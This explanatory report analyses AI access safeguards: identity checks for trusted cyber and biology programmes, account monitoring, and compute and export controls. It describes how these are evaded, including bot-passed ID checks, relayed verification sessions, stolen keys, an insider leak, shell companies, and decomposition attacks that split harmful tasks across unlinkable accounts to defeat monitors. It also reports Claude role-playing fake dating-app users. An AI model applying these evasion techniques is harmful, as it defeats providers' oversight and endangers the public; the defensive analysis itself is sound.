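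Individuals also go through Persona. Biometric Update describes a government ID check and other signals, such as the condition of the user's device. Individuals also need at least one physical security key, which holds a private cryptographic credential that nobody can copy off the key. At login, the website sends a fresh challenge and the key signs it. The signature is valid only for the real site's address, so a fake login page can't reuse it. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because software can sync or copy it. Members must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and text-message codes.

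Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements, according to OpenAI's current help pages. Earlier dates still circulate because OpenAI moved the deadline. It first announced that Advanced Account Security would become compulsory on 1 June, then in August gave 1 September as the deadline for adding a physical key. Biometric Update reported the September date.

A key provides much stronger evidence of control, but it shows only that someone has the key. If a member lends a colleague the key and any PIN it requires, the login looks normal.

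### Checks on biologists

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a programme for organisations, which puts more weight on purpose than the cyber programmes do. Applicants must show their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. The research must fit the institution's mission, which a university vaccine group could show more easily than a marketing company asking about viral proteins. The customer may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application.

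The terms also require the customer to name someone responsible for insider threats and to report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. Giving false information in the form counts as a serious breach of contract, and most customers must cover certain third-party claims if someone uses their access in violation of the terms.

OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, a more capable biology model, to narrower groups. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes extending access to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions, and to developers of defensive tools. Early participants include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. OpenAI can easily confirm that such institutions exist, but this does not establish which of their staff use the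 model or for what purpose.

Some cases in Anthropic's misuse report show that a biologist's affiliation can establish little about whether their work will be used for harm. In May 2026, the company found a researcher at a credible institution in an unsupported region using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic describes the people in its biology cases as working scientists and doesn't assert that they intended harm.

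This researcher could probably have proved that they were a real person affiliated with their institution, and perhaps that they had its authorisation. The provider would still have had to decide whether the experiments were a good idea, which is a scientific and political judgement that identity documents can't inform. Anthropic concludes from these cases that only trusted user programmes can offer frontier biological capabilities safely, because a classifier can't reliably identify intent. Identity checks can't identify intent either, but they can limit who gets access and record who those people are.

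### What is known about results

Most of the published numbers are about selected partners. Project Glasswing began with about 50 participants and added 150 organisations in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies in its programme, including Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike.

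Neither company reports on its programme pages how many members it has approved, how many applicants it has rejected, or how many members it has removed for misuse. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how often either check admits the wrong person.

There is also little information about how long reviews take. Anthropic publishes the targets in the table above but not actual waiting times, and says that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. OpenAI says that the identity check may be quick but sets no target for the whole review.

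Anthropic tells approved members to expect some refusals and classifier blocks even on work that their tier allows. OpenAI gives a similar warning for both of its tiers and advises members to contact support when a clearly defensive request fails. Neither company says how often this happens, so a penetration tester can't tell in advance how much approval will reduce refusals and blocks.

OpenAI's own verification process has gone wrong at least once. After correcting what it calls a technical issue, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes the case of a user who had been a member for more than a month. The user reapplied as instructed but was told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverifiable, and support said that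 it couldn't change the result. The same person appears to have passed one check and failed the next, although this is one person's account and OpenAI had warned that it would apply its current requirements.

Anthropic's misuse report describes misuse of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but, apart from one distillation case, not of Fable or Mythos. This is mildly encouraging and may partly reflect the tighter controls on the stronger models. But it is weak evidence of how verified members behave, because the verification programme covered Opus and Sonnet for part of the period and the report presents only selected cases.

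### Impostors and front companies

The obvious way to test an identity check is to hire people to apply under false identities and count how many are accepted, much as red-teamers test classifiers by trying to get past them. The companies report no such test on their programme pages, so the closest evidence comes from criminals' attacks on customer checks elsewhere.

Anthropic describes two methods used by a Russian-speaking group, one of which was creating accounts in bulk on exchanges and online marketplaces. Automated programs filled in the sign-up forms through disguised internet connections, paid services solved the puzzles meant to stop bots, and other automated tools passed the identity checks. The group then stored the verified accounts for later use.

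The group's other method was to send real people to a lookalike website that relayed everything to a genuine customer check. The victims passed with their real documents, while the group captured the documents and the verified session. The check correctly confirmed that a real person with a real ID had completed it, but failed to detect that the group controlled the session.

A hardware key protects a genuine member's account from theft, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a similar attack on an AI programme. An impostor could open a new account, register his own key, and then trick someone else into completing the identity check for that account. Comparing the selfie with the ID wouldn't expose the impostor, because the face and the document both belong to the victim.

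The misuse report doesn't say how many attempts failed, so it can't give a success rate. A simple calculation shows why even a good rate per application may not be enough. If each false application succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then at least one of k applications succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose a check stops 95% of false applications, so q = 0.05. An attacker with 20 stolen identities would have a 64% chance of getting at least one account. That chance falls if the provider notices that the applications share a device or payment method, because detecting one false application can then lead it to reject the others.

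Exchanges and marketplaces are a reasonable comparison for programmes that admit individuals after checking a photo ID and a selfie. They are a poorer comparison for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, where an impostor also needs a plausible organisation. Setting one up takes money and, for a small firm applying to Anthropic, at least a year of waiting. That will deter most thieves, but a government or a large company has the money and can wait. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI developer MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The case concerned ordinary access to models, but it shows that a separate legal entity can hide who is behind it.

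Genuine professional credentials can mislead too. One extortionist in the same report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into. A bounty record is good evidence that someone can find flaws, but if his claim was true, he was reporting some flaws and exploiting others.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

Many attackers avoid verification by using the account of someone who has already passed it. In one case, criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a lone activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political groups. In the provider's records, this activity appeared under the names of the keys' rightful owners.

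These cases show why keys must be replaced every seven days. That rule would have cut a three-week theft to a week at most, unless the thief could also reach where the company stored the new key. Red Team and Specialized customers who use Anthropic's API console must turn off ordinary API keys altogether.

Insiders don't need to steal access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had used Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and they used information from an earlier breach at another firm to guess the model's location. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it had no indication of activity beyond the contractor's systems.

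The contractor's employee would presumably have passed an identity check, and the result would have been correct. Controls on devices and network addresses, which the October rules require for the higher tiers, might have made the access harder to share.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A leak does become more likely as more people have access. If each approved person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 95% with 3,000 people (1 − 0.999^3000) and about 2.5% with 25, the limit for Specialized Access.

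Limiting the number of users therefore helps a great deal within one organisation, and it leaves investigators with a short list of suspects. It helps less across a whole programme, because a hundred organisations with 25 users each would have 2,500 approved people and about a 92% chance of a leak somewhere.

### What the provider can count on

When the check is correct, the provider has a named party it can hold to terms, investigate and cut off. This works best against people with something to lose. An accredited testing firm that attacks a stranger's network risks losing its access, accreditation and clients, and it knows that the provider has its name and usually its records.

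Revoking a user's access is also more effective when they must be verified again to return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. An organisation that loses Red Team Access would need a new legal name and new credentials to return.

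A verified name is less useful for tracing an attack when it belongs to the wrong party. If the attacker used a stolen account, the name leads to another victim, and if they used a front company, it may lead to an empty office. An insider who passes answers to an outsider is easier to trace because the name at least belongs to the right organisation, but by then the outsider already has the answers.

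## What does account monitoring add, and what if one actor holds many accounts?

Most identity checks happen before service begins, but account monitoring continues for as long as the account is used and judges it by what its user has done. It can therefore catch a verified member who turns to crime, and it also covers the many users whose identity was never checked. How well it works depends on *linkage*, the provider's ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to the same actor.

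### From a flagged request to a ban

Monitoring requires the provider to keep records of conversations, which reduces users' privacy. Software scores the traffic and flags some of it. Investigators then read the flagged conversations alongside the rest of the account's history and look for related accounts that share, for example, a payment card or an internet address. The provider can then warn the user, demand proof of identity or ban the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists similar stages and adds that the team tries to identify who is behind the activity when the evidence allows.

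In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus. Anthropic couldn't tell from the text alone whether the project was dangerous, because similar research can lead to vaccines. But the application implied that the researchers were civilians while placing the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found the platform, mentioned earlier, that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and banned all the associated accounts. Other investigations start with information from outside the provider. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that researches the Wagner mercenary company.

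In cases like these, the evidence comes from content but the penalty applies to the account. A wrongful ban denies the user every answer, while a classifier that wrongly blocks a question denies them only one, so human review is more worthwhile before a ban. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so treating them all as weapons work would have been wrong in most cases. A penalty can also affect an innocent customer, since disabling a stolen key stops the thief but interrupts the owner's service too.

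### Why a history can reveal what single requests hide

A Chinese app studio used Claude to play human users on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these fake users talking to at least 25,000 real ones. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character. An investigator who could see the whole operation had much better evidence than the model did in any one chat.

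Weak evidence can also add up within one account. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has a harmful project, and that each of this user's requests is of a kind that malicious users send 1.5 times as often as legitimate users do. These numbers are invented. A single request barely changes the odds, but if the requests are independent pieces of evidence, n of them multiply the odds by

1.5^n.

After 23 requests the factor is about 11,200, and the user is slightly more likely to be malicious than not. In the error bound for content-only rules, *x* is now a whole history instead of one request, and the two groups' histories can overlap much less than their single requests do. But assuming that requests are independent overstates how much the monitor learns from each new one. A virologist's questions resemble one another, so the tenth adds less information than the first.

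Account monitoring is much less useful when the provider can't tell that several accounts belong to the same person. If the malicious user sends each of the 23 requests from a different account and the provider can't connect them, the same calculation gives each account only about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being malicious. Attackers can split a project into innocuous steps, mix them with harmless requests, spread them over several accounts and retry whatever the monitor blocks.

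### Results when each user keeps one account

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested per-user monitoring on simulated histories of 10 to 400 prompts. Their monitor scores every prompt and keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones. A language model then reads these together and judges the user. A simpler monitor that kept only the latest prompts failed when harmless messages pushed the evidence out of its memory.

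The results use AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen malicious case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Judging users by their histories instead of judging each prompt separately raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small model trained to detect harmful prompts, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama-3-70B.

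That is a real improvement, but a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 still ranks about one in seven pairs of malicious and innocent accounts in the wrong order. If malicious users are rare, most of the accounts it flags will probably be innocent, so it is better suited to choosing accounts for a person to review than to banning them automatically. False alarms also rose considerably when malicious users diluted their histories with harmless prompts.

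Brown and colleagues assumed in their test that the provider could trace all of a user's prompts to one stable account. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but argue that each new account requires effort and perhaps another payment method, and that the rotation may itself look unusual. They also suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to obtain.

### Searching across accounts

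Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped the assumption of one account per user. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request for suspiciousness.
2. The system converts the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It uses the embedding to place the conversation in a cluster of similar ones, whichever accounts they came from.
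4. If the request looks suspicious enough, or the cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow the request.

Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. The monitor relies on the parts of one project resembling each other and doesn't identify who owns the accounts.

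The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among harmless conversations, mostly records of AI agents writing code or using websites.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

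The new monitor does better in both settings, but a campaign counts as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker had already obtained useful help. At a false-block rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations would also interrupt 14,700 of them. Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as that ratio grows.

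During two months of red-teaming, the monitor unexpectedly also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak tend to try variants of it from several accounts. Brown and colleagues still conclude that their approach "helps to catch but does not solve distributed cyber misuse".

### What a provider can't learn from its records

Suppose three new accounts each ask for one part of a program, and the three parts together would make a hacking tool. The accounts may belong to three strangers with unrelated projects, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, they don't show whether one person receives all the answers, so any monitor must treat the two cases identically. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limit holds however much computing power the monitor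 has and however well it understands the requests.

This is the argument against content-only rules again, with the provider's entire record in place of a single request. The size of the errors now depends on how ordinary users arrive. A harmful task in this analysis needs several parts, each of which legitimate users also request, and the provider can stop the task by withholding any one of them. There are two extremes:

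- **Ordinary users return in recognisable groups.** The provider blocks the first request for a chosen part from any unfamiliar group, then serves that group normally. Regular users lose very little, while an attacker who arrives through a new account gets blocked. On the data that Sun and colleagues collected, this stops every attacker who tries only once, at the cost of about 0.80% of comparable legitimate requests.
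- **Everyone arrives as an unlinkable newcomer.** Being new no longer distinguishes an attacker, so the provider has to withhold the part from everyone. Stopping every attack then means blocking 17.54% of comparable legitimate requests, or 1,998 out of 11,393.

For newcomers, the best possible trade-off is a straight line. If the provider blocks B comparable legitimate requests on average, and protects every task equally, the attackers' success rate is at least

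1 − B/1,998.

A provider willing to block only 1% of these requests, about 114, would leave the success rate at 94%. Reducing misses further requires proportionally more false blocks. Real services presumably fall between the extremes. When Sun and colleagues sorted ordinary users into groups at random, the median success rate at the same 1% limit was 80%, and most groupings had rates between 36% and 91%.

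These figures assume an ideal monitor and attackers who try only once. Retries make the monitor less effective even in the favourable case, where ordinary users are recognisable. With a 1% limit on false blocks, attackers succeed 37% of the time if they get two attempts and 92% of the time if they get sixteen. Part of that increase arises because honest users retry too, and each of their blocked retries counts towards the limit. If the provider instead counts each user once, and only when all their attempts fail, the formula no longer depends on the number of retries. But an attacker also learns from each decision what the monitor allows, while the provider doesn't learn whether a block was correct.

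### Ten monitoring policies and two limits

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused when asked directly. The tasks divided into 365 parts, each of which a model would supply when asked for it separately. The researchers also collected 11,393 benign requests that each asked for one of the same parts but were not combined into a harmful task. They considered a policy acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of these requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones.

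The researchers tested ten policies, including a baseline with no defence, and none stopped the attacks while meeting both limits. In the main test, the best deployable policy within the limits let 97.64% of attacks succeed. Another policy had an exact list of what every request provided, which no real provider would have. It stopped every attack, but only by blocking more than 22% of the comparable requests. On 11 groups of tasks held out from development, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

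An adapted version of the clustering monitor from Brown and colleagues blocked nothing at the setting chosen for it. This is consistent with the original's success in a 2026 test, which allowed higher false-block rates and used harmless conversations that weren't matched to the attacks. When they are matched, a cluster of similar requests may be one attacker's project or the work of several researchers with similar interests.

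Sun and colleagues also calculated that a monitor that knew which requests came from the same person would stop every attack without any false blocks, so the other policies fell short because they couldn't link requests this way. Possible remedies include stronger identity checks, limits on how much a new account can do, and a real cost for opening one.

The experiment doesn't show how often attacks succeed on a live service. The tasks were synthetic, a model wrote the comparable requests, and public data don't show how many ordinary users a provider can recognise. Many customers keep one account for months, which helps the provider, but if a service accepts new users, there will always be some the provider knows nothing about. The limit also applies only to projects that can be split into parts legitimate users want.

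### Actors that providers have caught

The largest publicly reported networks of linked accounts were used for distillation, which means copying a model by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report attributes distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese AI developers. The developers mostly reached Claude through reseller networks, which used stolen keys or opened accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. The table compares four of these campaigns with two other cases.

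| Activity | Accounts involved | Reported extent | After the bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba copying Claude | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 | Traffic quickly moved to the second pool |
| Moonshot copying Claude | 5,380 | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July 2026 | Not stated |
| Zhipu copying Claude | 273 | Over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days | Not stated |
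| Xiaomi copying Claude | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days | Not stated |
| Covert access platform for virologists | Not stated | Dozens of researchers | Operator returned within days |
| Two Chinese influence campaigns using ChatGPT | Two clusters, sizes not stated | Little or no audience response | Not stated |

These networks show why monitoring each account separately can fail. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through its 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made fewer than six requests a day, as an ordinary customer might. Anthropic therefore looks for signs of a reseller network across accounts and tries to trace them to an organisation, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require the holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and it bans the accounts of those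 who don't.

One account can also carry requests from many actors. Some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. Another account, used to draft a grant application about poxviruses, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treats each account as one person would combine these customers' requests into a single misleading history.

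Copying a model through distillation takes a very large number of answers, which gives the provider many chances to notice that accounts share infrastructure. Someone who needs only five answers for a harmful project leaves far fewer traces. Success in linking accounts used for distillation is therefore weak evidence that a provider could link the accounts behind a small project.

The reports give less information about detection speed. Anthropic's report describes three-week and month-long uses of stolen keys, but not how soon Anthropic first suspected them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the source for the last row of the table, gives neither the number of accounts banned nor the time to detection. One campaign shared images with an earlier operation, but OpenAI judged the overlap too weak to establish a connection. OpenAI's *Disrupting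 malicious uses of AI* (2025) does identify a returning actor, an influence operation that probably came from Russia.

Google also bans accounts for these kinds of misuse. In February, Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models, and said it had disabled the associated accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Gemini and on investigations at organisations that attackers had broken into. Such investigations can reveal misuse that the provider's own monitoring missed.

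These reports cover only detected misuse, and usually only a selection of it. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to study. It describes the cases in its September report as notable and novel, not typical. A count of bans can't show how much misuse a provider misses, since 1,000 bans could be 90% of the malicious accounts or 1% of them. Providers can also miss returning actors, because someone who comes back looks like a new customer unless the provider can link the new account to the old one.

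## What can controls on computing power, developers and exports guarantee?

Training a model as strong as the leading ones usually takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the developer has to buy or rent those chips from another company. This is harder to hide than asking a chatbot five questions, which a person can do unnoticed among millions of customers. Governments have therefore aimed several actor-targeted safeguards at chip buyers, cloud customers and the companies that train large models.

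### Why governments can control computing power through its buyers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues for using computing power, or compute, as a checkpoint. Chips are physical, so customs officers can stop a shipment, whereas anyone can copy a file. Compute is also easy to count. Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour and can convert those hours into total operations without looking at a customer's code or data. Finally, only a few firms, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, rent out compute at the scale frontier AI requires.

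Renting out a chip gives a supplier more control than selling it. After a sale, the exporting country can't take the chip back, and the buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud company knows how much computing power each customer is using and can cut off access at any time.

### The 2023 proposal for customer checks

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to adapt the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Their scheme had four main parts:

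1. The government sets a threshold, measured in total operations. They suggested starting at the level used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached, and reviewing it regularly.
2. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the cloud company identifies the firm, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who really own or control it. It also asks what the compute is for, and keeps records.
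3. The company reports customers that match a high-risk profile. Warning signs include unclear funding, a place on the Entity List, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need.
4. The Commerce Department hires enough skilled staff to run the scheme and enforce it.

They also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, so that customers couldn't simply rent elsewhere.

Banking shows why enforcement matters. American regulators barely enforced the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Complying with the banking rules also cost an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost much less because it would cover few customers.

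They were less confident that a provider could check a customer's purpose. Training a model and running one both take a lot of compute, and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. The number of chips and the way they are networked give some indication, but a provider would mostly have to rely on what the customer wrote on a form.

Customers could also split a project to stay below the threshold, as bank customers did when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Cloud companies could compare records to catch this, though antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. This linkage problem is easier to solve for computing power than for chatbots, because even a tenth of a very large training run is a large order, while a virology project may be split into questions that each look ordinary.

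### What became of the rule for cloud providers

The US government proposed a rule of this kind on 29 January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), it would also have covered foreign resellers and required reports on certain AI training by foreign customers. Egan and Heim's scheme covers only the largest users, foreign or domestic, whereas the proposed identity checks applied only to foreign customers but included smaller ones.

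In their comment on the proposal, Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but advised the government to delay the AI reporting requirement until allies had agreed to similar rules. Their advice makes sense because customers can buy the service from another country.

The rule seems to have remained a proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a policy database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the rule, describes it as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the close of the consultation in April 2024. Neither source lists a final version or a formal withdrawal.

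### Chip and cloud controls in late 2026

For years, American law restricted the export of chips but not their remote use from another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

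Policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2026, BIS began considering licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that this could allow sales of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture this year. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required approval for exports of advanced chips worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

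At the end of May, BIS said that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences. The bureau said this requirement dated from 2023 (Quartz, 2026), though Reuters had reported that some subsidiaries may have bought chips without a licence. The guidance did not tell data centres to stop using chips they already had (NTD, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*).

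The rule on renting came into force on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

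Exporters now also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

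This is a d(x, a) rule, where *x* is the type and amount of compute and *a* is where a company is headquartered. To apply it, a supplier has to find out who ultimately owns its customer's customers. The rule therefore brings back part of the 2024 proposal, but only for large amounts of compute and certain countries.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a large amount means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked to work as a unit. A company might therefore stay under it by renting from unlinked data centres, unless the government treats that as evasion.

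### A training-compute threshold, worked through

Other rules apply to the model a company trains, not to the chips it uses. California's vetoed SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the state's later law, SB 53, uses the same number. A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

**C ≈ 6 × N × D,**

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those.

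Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26.

This is just above the threshold. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a realistic rate for an H200, 30,000 chips would need about 116 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $167 million. With 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, C would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the model would fall below the threshold, though it would probably be almost as capable.

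The calculation describes an artifact, but the legal duties fall on whoever made it. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a simple way to find the few companies whose models might be dangerous, so that the law can require more of them without burdening everyone else. It isn't meant to mark the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous. Developers can also estimate C before training, long before anyone can test what the model does.

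### Duties based on revenue, and the case for regulating the whole developer

SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a compute test with a revenue test. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only if the company and its affiliates together also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law also requires reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers.

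New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act also uses the $500 million figure and gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base such duties on features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. The table compares the results of these tests for four invented developers, using a spending threshold of $1 billion.

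| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | Over 10^26? | Heaviest SB 53 duties? | Over $1 billion in spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 5 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $8 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lab with efficient methods | 3 × 10^25 | $800 million | $1.5 billion | No | No | Yes |
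| Maker of a small biology model | 10^23 | $5 million | $10 million | No | No | No |

The revenue test exempts companies that couldn't easily afford the paperwork, but also a start-up that has billions from investors and nothing to sell yet. The spending test covers the start-up and the efficient lab. None of the tests covers the maker of the small biology model, even though Egan and Heim warn that some specialised models need little compute and still raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Lowering the threshold far enough to include such models would also cover a huge number of harmless projects.

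The main argument for regulating the developer as a whole is that many risks aren't tied to a single model. Thieves may get into the company's network, managers may ignore a warning from staff, or researchers may use an unreleased model carelessly. A developer can also make a model much stronger after its main training run, for example by giving it more time to reason before it answers. A law that applies to the company can cover all of this without a new threshold for each technique.

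Regulating whole companies has drawbacks too. A firm may have to document harmless products, and a wealthy group might move its AI work into a separate company to avoid the rules, which is presumably why SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue. The regulator must also be able to find the company and fine it, so it has very little power over a secretive developer in another country.

### The June 2026 directive

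On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model.

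Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order allowed to use them. Its other models stayed available.

The error bound from the content-only argument explains the decision. If a provider's records contain nothing about nationality, the provider can't tell Americans from foreigners, so its false-block and miss rates must add up to at least 1. Because the order allowed no exceptions, the miss rate had to be 0, which meant blocking every permitted user. Anthropic did have weak evidence, such as billing addresses, but such evidence can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from her American neighbour.

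An actor-targeted rule becomes a ban on the artifact when nobody can identify those actors and the provider can't risk a mistake. A chip exporter can hold a shipment while it checks the buyer, but a chatbot provider with hundreds of millions of users has to decide within seconds.

Anthropic had recently changed its privacy policy to let it ask users for identity documents in certain circumstances. In *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, Gizmodo doubted that this would bring the model back. The policy accepted driving licences, which generally don't prove American citizenship. Even if it had required passports, Anthropic would have had to check an enormous number of people before restoring the service.

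The government's reasons are only partly public. The directive cited national security authorities, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials were reacting to the bypass Amazon researchers had reported, and said it had received only verbal evidence of it. It argued that withdrawing every model with such a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

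When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). His statement doesn't explain why the order used nationality as the test. Foreign attackers may have been the main worry, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also affected that month, when it was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

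Mythos 5 returned first, after the government approved access on 26 June for a set of US organisations that Anthropic could identify by name. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the decision followed security commitments by Anthropic, which promised to give the government early access to important new models, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a classifier to block the reported technique.

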